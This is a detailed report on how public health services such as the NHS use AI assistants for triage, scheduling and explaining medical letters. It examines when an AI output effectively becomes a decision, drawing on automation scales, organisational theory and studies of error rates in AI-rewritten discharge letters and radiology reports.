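# AI assistants in public health services: what they may explain, translate and propose, and what people must decide

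## How public health services use AI assistants

In this report, a public health service is a system through which a state provides or pays for medical care, such as the National Health Service (NHS) in the United Kingdom. An AI assistant is software, usually built on a language model, that converses with patients or staff and produces information, translations or suggestions. Health services have begun to offer these assistants to both patients and staff. In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (July 2026), NHS England promises a triage tool in the NHS App for every user by April 2028, a national rollout of software that transcribes and summarises consultations, and Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, for more than 500,000 staff.

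Typing up a consultation is office work, but telling a patient who hoped to see a doctor that a pharmacist is enough affects who gets care and how soon. To see which of these jobs software could take over, it helps to know what choices a health service makes between someone asking for help and getting it, and who has usually made them.

### The path of a request for care

Suppose a 74-year-old woman's hip has been getting worse for a year. She rings her general practitioner (GP), the family doctor through whom patients in Britain usually reach the rest of the health service, and a receptionist answers. At this stage, called first contact, the receptionist may ask what is wrong or just look for a free appointment.

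A receptionist who asks why a patient wants care has begun triage, which means sorting requests for care by how urgent they are and which service should handle them. The result for each patient is called a disposition, such as emergency department now, a GP appointment this week, or self-care. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, a study of England's urgent-care telephone line, defines a disposition as a general category of service and a time frame. Other countries have their own lists of dispositions. According to *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, nurses on Australia's healthdirect helpline could transfer a caller to the ambulance service, tell them to see a doctor within 4 hours, 24 hours, 72 hours or two weeks, or advise them to look after themselves at home. Nurses and doctors have traditionally done triage, though receptionists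 also do some of it.

Scheduling turns the disposition into an appointment with a particular clinician at a set place and time. Receptionists and hospital booking clerks do most of this, though patients increasingly do some of it themselves. *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, notes that patients can already book GP appointments in the app, and that 102 acute hospital trusts let them change or cancel hospital appointments. The work is mostly clerical, but when slots are scarce, giving one to a patient means another patient goes without.

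The GP examines the woman's hip and refers her to a surgeon, and she joins a waiting list. Her clinical priority is her place in the order of treatment, based on her need as well as when she joined the list. A hospital specialist usually sets it and can move her up if she can no longer walk.

Another question is whether she is entitled to this care from the service, and how much of it. Legislators and managers write the criteria, and an assessor applies them to the person. The question may never come up for the operation, but it does when she goes home and needs help washing. In Australia, a rules-based algorithm now plays a large part in answering it for older people.

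A decision at an early step can rule out the later ones. If triage ends in self-care, the patient gets no appointment, joins no waiting list and never meets the surgeon who might have spotted a mistake. The health service has also been most relaxed about who carries out the early steps. The NHS's *Clinical Decision Support API standards*, which govern how its urgent-care computer systems exchange information, provide for triage by a clinician, by a call handler without clinical training, or by the patient alone with a screen.

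### Three kinds of software

News reports use "AI" for at least three kinds of software, and they go wrong in different ways.

Language-model assistants are the newest kind. A language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to compose its replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. A patient can describe a problem in ordinary words, in any order and in many languages, and get a fluent answer. Nobody wrote or checked that answer in advance, and a small change in the wording of the question can produce a different one.

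Statistical predictors estimate how likely an event is from a fixed set of facts about a patient, not from a conversation. They use a formula that researchers have fitted to the records of earlier patients. For example, the online health check in the NHS App uses a formula identified in NHS England's *Electronic instructions for use of NHS Health Check online* (2025) as QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. These predictors give only a probability, so somebody still has to choose how high the risk must be before a doctor offers treatment.

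A rules-based algorithm uses fixed, written rules to turn answers into a result, without learning or conversation. The same answers always lead to the same result, and anyone with access to the rules can identify and challenge the rule that produced it.

A product can use a language model to conduct the conversation and written rules to decide what care to recommend, so its label is a poor guide to how it works. NHS England describes its new triage tool as AI that adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers. This description also fits a rules-based algorithm that the NHS has used on the telephone since 2005.

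### Call handlers and their scripts

That algorithm is NHS Pathways, and it shows how far health services had gone in delegating triage before language models existed. All of England's NHS 111 service uses it, as do half of the country's ambulance services. NHS 111 is the phone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. NICE's *Non-emergency telephone access and call handlers* records that it replaced an earlier line, NHS Direct. Nurses did the triage on that line. "Health Advisors" now answer the calls; the service trains them to use the software, but they have no clinical qualification.

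NHS Digital's *How it works* explains that the adviser reads out questions in order of danger. Module 0, the first set, covers consciousness, breathing, choking, fits and conditions that callers tend to recognise correctly, such as a heart attack or stroke. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise the adviser moves to Module 1, picks the site of the main symptom on a picture of the body, and asks a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. This continues until the questions lead to a disposition, the call ends early or a clinician takes over. In general, the longer the questions go on, the milder the problem. Only clinicians can open Module 2, where they check an adviser's result or take on a call that has become too complicated for the script. NHS Pathways directs the caller to a service that can deal with the first danger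 the answers cannot safely exclude, without making a diagnosis.

Advisers can dispatch an ambulance or book some kinds of appointment themselves, according to *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, another study of NHS 111. It is less clear whether the advisers are the ones deciding. *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, NHS Digital's official instructions for use, states that the software itself "makes a clinical triage decision", but also tells clinicians not to rely solely on its output.

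NHS 111 handles more than 50,000 calls a day, as Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. Advisers send about 24% of callers straight to emergency care, refer 8% to a GP, dentist or pharmacy, and advise self-care for 15%. About half go to a clinician, usually a nurse, who calls back and repeats the triage with different software.

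This double handling let the researchers compare the script with the clinicians on the same patients. They tracked what happened to callers in the 24 hours after 98,946 calls made in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. Of the people whom advisers had rated as needing care within two hours, 20.8% went to an emergency department, compared with 46.0% of those whom clinicians had rated that way. The clinicians' urgent ratings were therefore a much better sign that someone would go to an emergency department, but the clinicians also missed more of the people who went. Among those patients, advisers had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, and clinicians 80.4%. Hospital staff judged 3,003 of the arrivals to be very urgent or in need of resuscitation. Advisers had rated 52.5% of these patients as needing care within an hour, and clinicians 23.2%.

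The comparison probably makes the clinicians look somewhat better than they were, because they spoke to the patient last, and people told to go to hospital are more likely to go. It also leaves out every call that an adviser resolved without a clinician. Even so, it shows fairly clearly that the script sends too many people to urgent care and that the clinicians who correct it sometimes correct too far. A human check on a cautious system therefore makes it more efficient, but not necessarily safer. Clinicians had given a non-urgent rating to 18.6% of the 7,931 calls that ended in a hospital admission, and the odds of such a rating varied about sixteenfold between clinicians near the two ends of the range.

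### Babylon

Babylon Health, a London start-up that began contracting with the NHS in 2015, promised much more than NHS Pathways, which was developed within the health service. *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?* (Powell, 2026) traces the company's rise and its bankruptcy in 2023. Babylon offered GP at Hand, an NHS practice that saw patients online, and a symptom-checking chatbot, which it said had outscored human GPs on a major medical test. Reviewers in *The Lancet* concluded in November 2018 that the company's study gave no convincing evidence that the chatbot could outperform doctors in any realistic situation.

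Doctors began testing the chatbot themselves. In February 2019 the cancer specialist David Watkins posted a video in which he played a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump, a possible sign of breast cancer. The chatbot asked about pregnancy and breastfeeding, then listed osteoporosis, a bone disease, among the most likely explanations. Watkins later pointed out on the BBC that the British medicines regulator had never regulated the chatbot as a diagnostic tool.

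GP at Hand caused a different kind of problem by attracting mostly young and healthy patients. The NHS paid it the same flat rate as any other practice, about £120 per patient at the time, on the understanding that healthy patients subsidise sick ones. By 2019 more than 50,000 people had registered, all counted as patients of one London borough, and critics held the practice partly responsible for a £22 million shortfall in the local budget. Other practices kept the patients who cost more, and Powell argues that those patients became less likely to get timely care. Even if a chatbot's answers are all correct, a digital route into the service can change who gets care because it suits some people better than others.

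Babylon also took its model to Rwanda, where its service, Babyl, had about 2 million members by May 2018, roughly 30% of the country's adults. The chatbot it launched there that year did not at first cover malaria or tuberculosis. When the company collapsed in August 2023, its withdrawal threatened to disrupt care for 2.8 million people. In England, it had won a contract to build a digital-first service for Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000. The local hospital trust ended that contract eight years early, after 5,000 people had signed up.

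### Why services want assistants now

The problems that Babylon promised to solve remain. Many GP practices in England release appointments when the phone lines open, which produces what NHS England calls the "8am rush". At the Sussex practice that first tried the new triage tool, 29% fewer people queued on the phone. Managers understandably like this figure, but it comes from one practice and does not show that the right patients got the appointments.

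Services are also short of staff. Sexton and colleagues note that services may turn to non-clinical triage because they struggle to recruit and keep clinicians, and the same reasoning applies to software. NHS England reports that note-taking tools in the emergency department of St George's Hospital in London saved clinicians an average of 47 minutes a shift, enough for each to see one more patient. Assistants can also help with language barriers. A patient who shares no language with the receptionist has to wait for an interpreter or bring a relative, whereas an assistant can reply at once, at any hour, in the language the patient writes in.

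Many patients already use AI chatbots without waiting for their health service to provide one. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for health. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% had used them this way in the past year. Good Morning America reported another KFF finding, that the share of Americans who consult AI about health at least monthly rose from 17% in 2024 to 29%. Worldwide, OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader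 ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

Very little of this happens on a health service's own software. *The tortoise and the hare of care*, a December 2025 survey by the American venture fund Rock Health, found that 23% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health information and 5% had used a chatbot from their healthcare provider. Younger and richer people use chatbots for health more, so the users are not a cross-section of patients. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 used them for this purpose, against 17% of those aged 65 and over, and 48% of people on high incomes did so, against 28% of those on low incomes. This pattern is uncomfortably close to the clientele of GP at Hand, although *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, finds some of the biggest recent increases among people aged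 45 and older.

Most people seem to use chatbots alongside a doctor. More than half of the recent users in a survey by West Health (2026) and the pollster Gallup used AI before or after an appointment. But some people use chatbots instead of seeing a doctor, partly because care is hard to get. *AI in NHS care* (2026), by Healthwatch, which collects patients' views of health services in England, describes one person who asked ChatGPT because the earliest appointment was 12 days away, and another who did so after an exhausting attempt to get help from NHS 111.

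King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026, found that 15% of the British public had consulted a chatbot about their health instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Among everyone who had used one for health advice, 25% gave long NHS waits as one of their main reasons, and 39% had been unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. The second group wanted triage and got it from a consumer product that no health service had chosen. Of all these users, 21% had at some point decided against seeing a professional because of something a chatbot told them. Some of their complaints were surely too minor to need a doctor, but as the King's researchers point out, there is no way to know which ones without clinical oversight.

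## What makes an output advice or a decision

A chatbot that talks someone out of seeing a doctor has only given advice, because that person can still ring the surgery. A health service's own software does more than advise if it says the same thing and also closes the patient's request, because nobody at the surgery will ring back and the patient has to start again or give up.

The formal decision is the signature, or the click that stands in for one, and it records who answers for the outcome. The effective decision is the step that settles what happens to the patient, whoever signs. An advisory output affects a patient's care only after a person who is free to reject it acts on it. When a hospital specialist reads a referral letter, thinks about it and puts the patient on the urgent list, she makes both the formal and the effective decision. If she signs forty letters that a secretary has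 already sorted into piles, the secretary has probably made most of the effective decisions.

### Who signs and who decides

Scholars of public administration noticed this gap long before AI assistants existed. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's observation that an agency formally grants or refuses a benefit, but the official who deals with the applicant decides in practice. They then trace how computers changed that official's role in the Dutch student-grant system.

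At first the officials had wide leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision, and the officer, who was still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. Under a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. A decade later students were increasingly entering their own data, so the clerks' role began to disappear as well.

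The officers had therefore stopped making the decisions in practice several years before the law removed their formal power to do so. Much of their discretion passed to the people who designed the software, who had to turn vague legal terms into exact rules. A Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses. Students also benefited, because the software did not take officials' personal impressions into account. The head of the grants department had once seen a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

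Bovens and Zouridis wrote about agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed legal rules, and they left open whether nursing would change in the same way. Triage from a script seems more like processing grant applications than bedside nursing.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why someone with the power to overrule may seldom use it. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate. With probability *E*, she learns enough about the options to judge for herself and picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing without that knowledge would probably be worse. If the subordinate has a proposal with probability *e*, he has real authority in (1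 − *E*) × *e* of cases.

Suppose an assistant always has a proposal ready, and a nurse properly examines one in five. Then *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 1, and the assistant's proposals settle 80% of the cases, although the nurse could have overruled any of them. Accepting a proposal without examining it is sensible when she knows little about the case and the proposals are usually good. The model also predicts that superiors will accept more proposals when they have too much to oversee or too little time, which is roughly the case in a health service that buys triage software.

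The comparison is imperfect because the subordinate in the model has his own interests, such as a career. An assistant has no career, but managers may have configured it to offer fewer appointments, and a nurse who accepts its proposals without reading them also accepts that policy.

### Levels of automation

Engineers faced the same problem when designing machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and proposed a scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later used a ten-level version of the scale to help designers choose which functions to automate and how much.

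At level 1 the human works without help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether. Ten levels may be more than anyone needs in practice. MITRE, an American research organisation, mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three.

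For a health service, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what happens when nobody responds. If a busy nurse does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

The scale describes how a system chooses an action, but a system can also automate the work before and after that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If a nurse makes every triage decision herself but works from an assistant's summaries, her choice is lightly automated while the information behind it is heavily automated. The levels also do not show whether she has time to use her veto.

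### Five tests

Together, the scale and the studies of organisations suggest five questions to ask about any output:

1. Does it take effect if nobody acts?
2. Can a person replace it?
3. Does that person have the information, the time and the standing to do so?
4. Does the patient see options or only a result?
5. Can someone undo the result before it does harm?

The system's specification usually defines what happens when staff ignore a proposal. If the proposal lapses, it cannot change the patient's care by itself. But a patient whose request nobody handles is still waiting, so a service that relies on proposals lapsing also needs someone to look for forgotten requests.

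To replace an output, staff need an override, which lets them substitute their own result for the system's. A button to report a problem is not enough if the original result stands in the meantime. Some services have no override, including Australia's assessment of older people for home care.

Many arrangements for human review fail in practice because reviewers lack the information, time or authority to overrule the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from Polish job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny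 from above.

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses "quasi-automation" for a system that is automated except for a human who rubber-stamps its results. One example is EU border control, where guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner's signs of quasi-automation include too little time, poor qualifications and missing information. Heavy personal liability is a less obvious sign, since an organisation may keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. Wagner also thinks a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks real authority. Rare disagreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion but weak proof, because a careful nurse working with an excellent system would also rarely disagree.

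Patients know things that staff and software do not, so it matters which options they see. If a patient sees a same-day appointment, a routine appointment and a pharmacy, with a sentence on what each is for, they can notice that the suggested option does not fit. A patient shown only "pharmacy" may not realise they could ask for something else.

Whether someone can undo a result depends as much on the illness as on the software. Correcting Monday's mistake on Thursday is soon enough for most patients with sore knees, but may be too late for a patient who is struggling to breathe.

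### One patient, five designs

Suppose a 61-year-old man writes to his GP practice at 8 a.m. on a Monday. He has been getting more breathless for a week and now has to stop halfway up the stairs. The cause could be a chest infection, but it could also be heart failure or a blood clot in the lungs, so someone should assess him that day. The practice's assistant under-triages him, rating his case as less urgent than it is. What happens next depends on how the system is designed.

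| Design | If nobody acts | Can staff replace it? | Information, time and standing | What the patient sees | Can someone undo it before harm? | Who effectively decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists services | Nothing happens | Staff are not involved | He knows his symptoms, perhaps not what they mean | Options | Yes, if he chooses again soon | The patient |
| Proposes, and a nurse confirms | Nothing happens | Yes | Depends on her workload | A result | Yes, until she confirms, and later if someone notices | The nurse, or the assistant if she approves unread |
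| Takes effect after 30 minutes | The proposal goes through | Yes, for 30 minutes | Only for requests she reaches | A result | Only if someone notices in time | The nurse for what she reads, the assistant for the rest |
| Books directly | The booking stands | Only afterwards | Only if someone checks bookings | A result | Only if someone notices in time | The assistant |
| Gives self-care advice and closes the request | The request stays closed | Only if staff review closed requests | Usually none, as nobody receives the message | A result, worded as advice | Only if he comes back or staff check | The assistant |

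When the assistant only lists services, it might mistakenly put a routine appointment at the top. The patient may follow that suggestion but can also pick the emergency department, and nothing happens until they choose. The patient has this choice only if the list is complete. If the assistant leaves out same-day appointments because it has rated the patient as routine, it has already decided that they will not get one.

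In the second design, the assistant proposes an appointment in ten days and a nurse has to confirm it. If she reads the patient's message, notices what he wrote about the stairs and phones him, she has made the decision. If she has forty proposals to clear before her clinic starts and approves his with the rest, the assistant has made the decision, even though she signed it. A busy morning is therefore enough to shift the decision from the nurse to the assistant, without any change to the software.

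If proposals take effect automatically after 30 minutes, the number of requests affects how many a nurse can decide herself. Say forty requests arrive at 8 a.m. and she needs three minutes to read each one properly. By 8.30 she has read ten, and the other thirty proposals take effect unread. If only ten requests had arrived, she would have read them all. Binns and Veale (2021) warn of this kind of selective automation in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, where a process has adequate human input overall but not for some of the people who go through it. The practice's records might not show the problem, since a proposal the nurse read and accepted can look the same as one she never opened.

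An assistant that books appointments directly is in effect making the decision every time. The nurse can still move the man to an earlier slot, and he can ring to complain, but someone has to notice the mistake first. His appointment at least puts his name on a list that a member of staff may look at.

In the last design, which looks the mildest on the screen, the assistant tells him to rest and to get in touch again if he feels worse, then closes his request. He can ignore the advice, but closing the request is a refusal, which he may not recognise as one. Nobody at the practice knows that he wrote. He can still call an ambulance or send a new request, but the service has told him that he does not need to. If the software reports closed requests only when staff ask for them, it is working at level 8, higher on the scale than the design that books him an appointment.

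### Defaults, ranked lists and summaries

An output can settle the outcome without proposing anything. Suppose the nurse's form opens with "routine" already selected. If she can change it with one click, the default is close to advice. If changing it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, but keeping it requires neither, the default is a decision that she can appeal. The choice of default also matters because staff in a hurry will waste some appointments if the form starts at "urgent" and miss some sick people if it starts at "routine".

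A ranked list can be advice for some patients and a decision for others. Suppose the assistant sorts ninety requests by urgency, and staff work down the list until the same-day appointments run out at number 25. For the first 25 patients, the ranking affects only the order in which staff read their requests. Nobody reads patient 26's request, so for him the ranking is the decision, even though no one refused him anything. Binns and Veale point out that attention to the final step of a process can distract from automated steps like this one. To keep the list advisory, someone would have to look at every request, at least briefly, before the appointments ran out.

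Summaries are harder to classify, because they can leave out information that a decision depends on. Suppose the breathless man mentioned, near the end of a long message, that one of his calves was swollen. The two symptoms together suggest that a clot may have travelled from his leg to his lungs, which is an emergency. The assistant's summary omits the swollen calf. The nurse has time, authority and good judgement, but she relies on the summary and books him in for the next day. She made the decision without the information she needed to make it well, and she had no way of knowing that. A link to the original message helps only if she opens it, and if she reads every original, the summary saves her no time. The practice would need to compare a sample of summaries with the original messages to learn how often they leave out something that matters.

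### Influence and control

Every output influences the person who reads it, but that does not make every output a decision. A colleague's hunch and a poster in the waiting room also influence people, and if those were decisions too, the word would no longer help anyone work out what to fix. One could still object that every output is a decision and "advisory" just a comforting label, because a list, a default or a summary can settle an outcome. The EDPS comes close to this view when it observes that a recommendation often rests on a series of intermediate decisions that the system has already made.

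An output influences a decision if it makes a person more likely to choose one thing than another. It controls the outcome if it takes effect even when it is wrong, because nobody who could stop it does. A service can test which is happening by adding invented requests with deliberately wrong proposals to the nurse's queue and counting how many she corrects. The assistant only influences her if she corrects nearly all of them, but it controls the outcome if most go through. Her ordinary rate of agreement cannot show this, because a nurse who accepts 98% of proposals may be checking all of them or none.

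Control can also cover some kinds of case and not others. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, in which a worker accepts a boss's authority when the boss's decision determines what the worker does, within an "area of acceptance". A nurse who questions every proposal about breathlessness but approves those about sore throats without checking them has accepted the assistant's authority over sore throats. That may be a good arrangement if the service chose it knowingly and checks the results, but it is worse if the service believes that a nurse is deciding those cases.

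Control is a matter of degree, so there has to be a threshold for treating a process as automated. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. This seems right, because people find it hard to notice their own automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The EU's highest court took a similar view of credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

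Even a truly advisory output can do great harm. *When Is a Decision Automated?* describes a Dutch system that assessed families for the risk of benefit fraud. The system did not make the decisions, yet thousands of families went into debt because of its assessments, and more than a thousand children ended up in care.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that searching for a human decision-maker is worth much. He concludes that the legal right to one has failed to make decisions accurate or protect people's dignity, and that the law needs ways to foster human agency beyond putting a person in the loop. This is a good reason to look beyond the questions about staff. Showing patients the options and ensuring that someone can reverse a result in time both offer some protection, even when the nurse approves everything unread.

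When people choose a design, they make a decision about patients well before any patient writes in. A manager who sets a 30-minute limit, knowing that forty requests arrive at once and that one nurse is on duty, has decided that most of them will go unread. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, wants American health agencies to face such choices openly. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* (2026), she proposes that they first ask whether AI should have a part in a given decision at all, and how far it would displace human judgement. Under her proposal, an agency that then wants to go ahead with a high-impact use would put its assessment to the public.

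## Explaining health information to patients

Global Government Forum's *NHS App Roadmap highlights latest pilots, priorities and plans* (2026) lists help with understanding test results among NHS England's plans for the app. Although an explanation does not book or refuse anything, patients act on what they understand, and a wrong explanation from an assistant can keep someone at home who needs a doctor.

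### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a 58-year-old woman opens a letter in the app. It says her eGFR is 52 and the kidney clinic has returned her GP's referral, and it asks her to repeat the blood test. She could ask an assistant four quite different questions.

A patient reading a medical letter might ask what eGFR means. It is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood, and that definition is the same for every patient. Explaining a term takes medical knowledge but no judgement about the individual patient, so an assistant can do it if someone has checked its definitions. Shortening the whole letter is harder, because whoever does it must decide which information she can do without.

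If a patient asks how to book a repeat test, the assistant needs up-to-date local information but no clinical judgement. It should look the answer up in the service's own directory, because a language model may have learned another region's rules or last year's opening hours. If the patient asks which service to use, that is a request for triage, which does require clinical judgement.

Whether a patient should worry about an eGFR of 52, a measure of kidney function, is a clinical question. If her result was 54 a year ago, her kidneys have been fairly stable and her GP may only need to monitor them. If it was 85 last month, something may be damaging them quickly and she needs urgent care. The answer also depends on her other illnesses and the painkillers she takes. The result includes none of this information, so somebody has to know what to ask, weigh the answers and be accountable for the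 conclusion.

A patient might also ask why the clinic returned the referral. Someone has already made that decision, so a truthful answer depends on the record of what they decided and why. A new medical opinion would help only if she wants to know whether the clinic was right.

### Letters and reports in plain language

Most of the research is about rewriting documents. Radiology reports, which specialists write about scans and X-rays for other doctors, are a well-studied case. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, pooled 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 on average for the originals and 4.04 for the rewritten versions. The reading level of CT scan reports fell from university level to one suitable for children aged 11 to 13,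 according to a formula based on word and sentence length.

These readers rated how well they felt they understood, but people can feel that they understand a text they have misread. Studies of discharge letters, which patients receive when they leave hospital, have tested comprehension directly. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which each person read two original summaries and two that GPT-4 had rewritten. Scores on a four-question test were 1.2 points higher for the rewritten summaries, and the gains were larger among Black and Hispanic readers and people who knew less about health. However, 486 of the 1,039 participants dropped out, disproportionately Black people and people without a degree, so the result is least certain for the groups that seemed to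 benefit most.

Even readers with medical training may understand more from a clearer letter. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports two Italian studies. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with the AI-written letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3, respectively.

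Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, compared what readers learned from hospital discharge letters and from GPT-4's rewritten versions. Four physicians listed 24 safety points for each of three letters, such as changes to medication and warning signs. Then 48 trained patient actors read both versions of one letter, in random order, and wrote down what they had learned. They missed 34.8% of the points after reading the hospital's version and 24.3% after reading GPT-4's. The rewriting helped most with medication, where the share of points stated in full rose from 50.8% to 66.9%, and least with advice on lifestyle and managing the disease. Conditions were favourable because the actors could scroll back while answering and most of those who reported their education had a university degree.

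Readability formulas are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* (Cork and Hopcroft, 2025), ChatGPT rewrote 23 fictional letters by British specialists. Four of five formulas showed no significant improvement, partly because replacing technical terms with explanations had lengthened the letters from an average of 244 words to 348. Yet the 15 patient representatives rated their overall understanding at 4.46 out of 5 for the rewritten letters and 3.12 for the originals.

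A health minister told Parliament in November 2025 that text in the NHS App should suit a reading age of nine to 11 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that AI models could not consistently write at the American sixth-grade level, for children of about 11 or 12. Simpler text can also be less accurate. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* cites work in which rewritten reports stayed clinically accurate only at about the eleventh-grade level, for readers of 16 or 17.

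### Errors and omissions

Across the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, 7.2% of rewritten radiology reports contained an error. Two of the studies separately counted clinically significant errors, which appeared in 0.9% of reports. Cork and Hopcroft note that England had 124.5 million outpatient appointments in 2022–23, each of which typically produces a letter. If the same low rate held for those letters, more than a million a year would contain a clinically significant error.

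Error rates vary with the task and with how closely researchers check. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) describes a German trial with 200 cancer patients, in which simplifying the reports with AI cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two. Radiologists who reviewed the rewritten reports found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. Some mistakes involve only a few words. If a radiologist writes "no definite fracture" and the patient's version reads "no fracture", the patient doesn't learn that the radiologist was unsure, and so loses a reason to come back if the pain continues.

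Omissions are more worrying than clumsy wording because a patient cannot notice what is missing. In the study by Holderried and colleagues, GPT-4 dropped five of the 72 safety points from its letters, and the researchers left those five out of the comparison. If they had counted them as missed, readers of GPT-4's letters would have missed about 30% of the points instead of 24%, and the improvement would have been about half as large.

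The models in most of these studies are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but omissions are still common. *OmitEHR* (2026) examined 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, meant for staff rather than patients. For each summary, software listed ten possible omissions and two clinicians judged them independently. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the clinicians agreed that at least one omission mattered.

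Having a doctor approve every letter only partly solves the problem of omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-written text and physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. In another study it cites, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4%. A service would do better to list the items that every letter must keep, such as new medicines, warning signs and follow-up dates, and have ordinary software copy them across unchanged. It should also show the original next to the plain version, which patients want, according to research that Alabed and colleagues cite.

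### g-AMIE

An assistant can also talk to patients about their symptoms without giving individualised medical advice. Google built a version of its medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to do this, called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines individualised medical advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's situation or a recommendation tailored to their needs, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of lifestyle. g-AMIE takes the patient's history but may not give such advice, and a physician later decides what to tell the patient.

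The system has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses and medication, lists possible diagnoses that the patient does not see, and asks more questions to narrow the list. It then shows the patient a summary to correct. A guardrail agent screens each reply before it is sent and tries up to three times to remove any advice. After the chat, a third agent writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

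The physician sees the note and the message beside the full transcript, on a screen that Google calls the clinician cockpit. They can edit both, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is level 5, since no advice goes out if the physician does nothing.

To test the system, actors played patients in 60 scenarios by text chat. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed every note without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written it, and another group of physicians rated the results.

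| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning symptoms that the examiners had listed in advance, 64.2% against 40.0% and 51.7% in the two human groups. The actors preferred talking to it. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than holding a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

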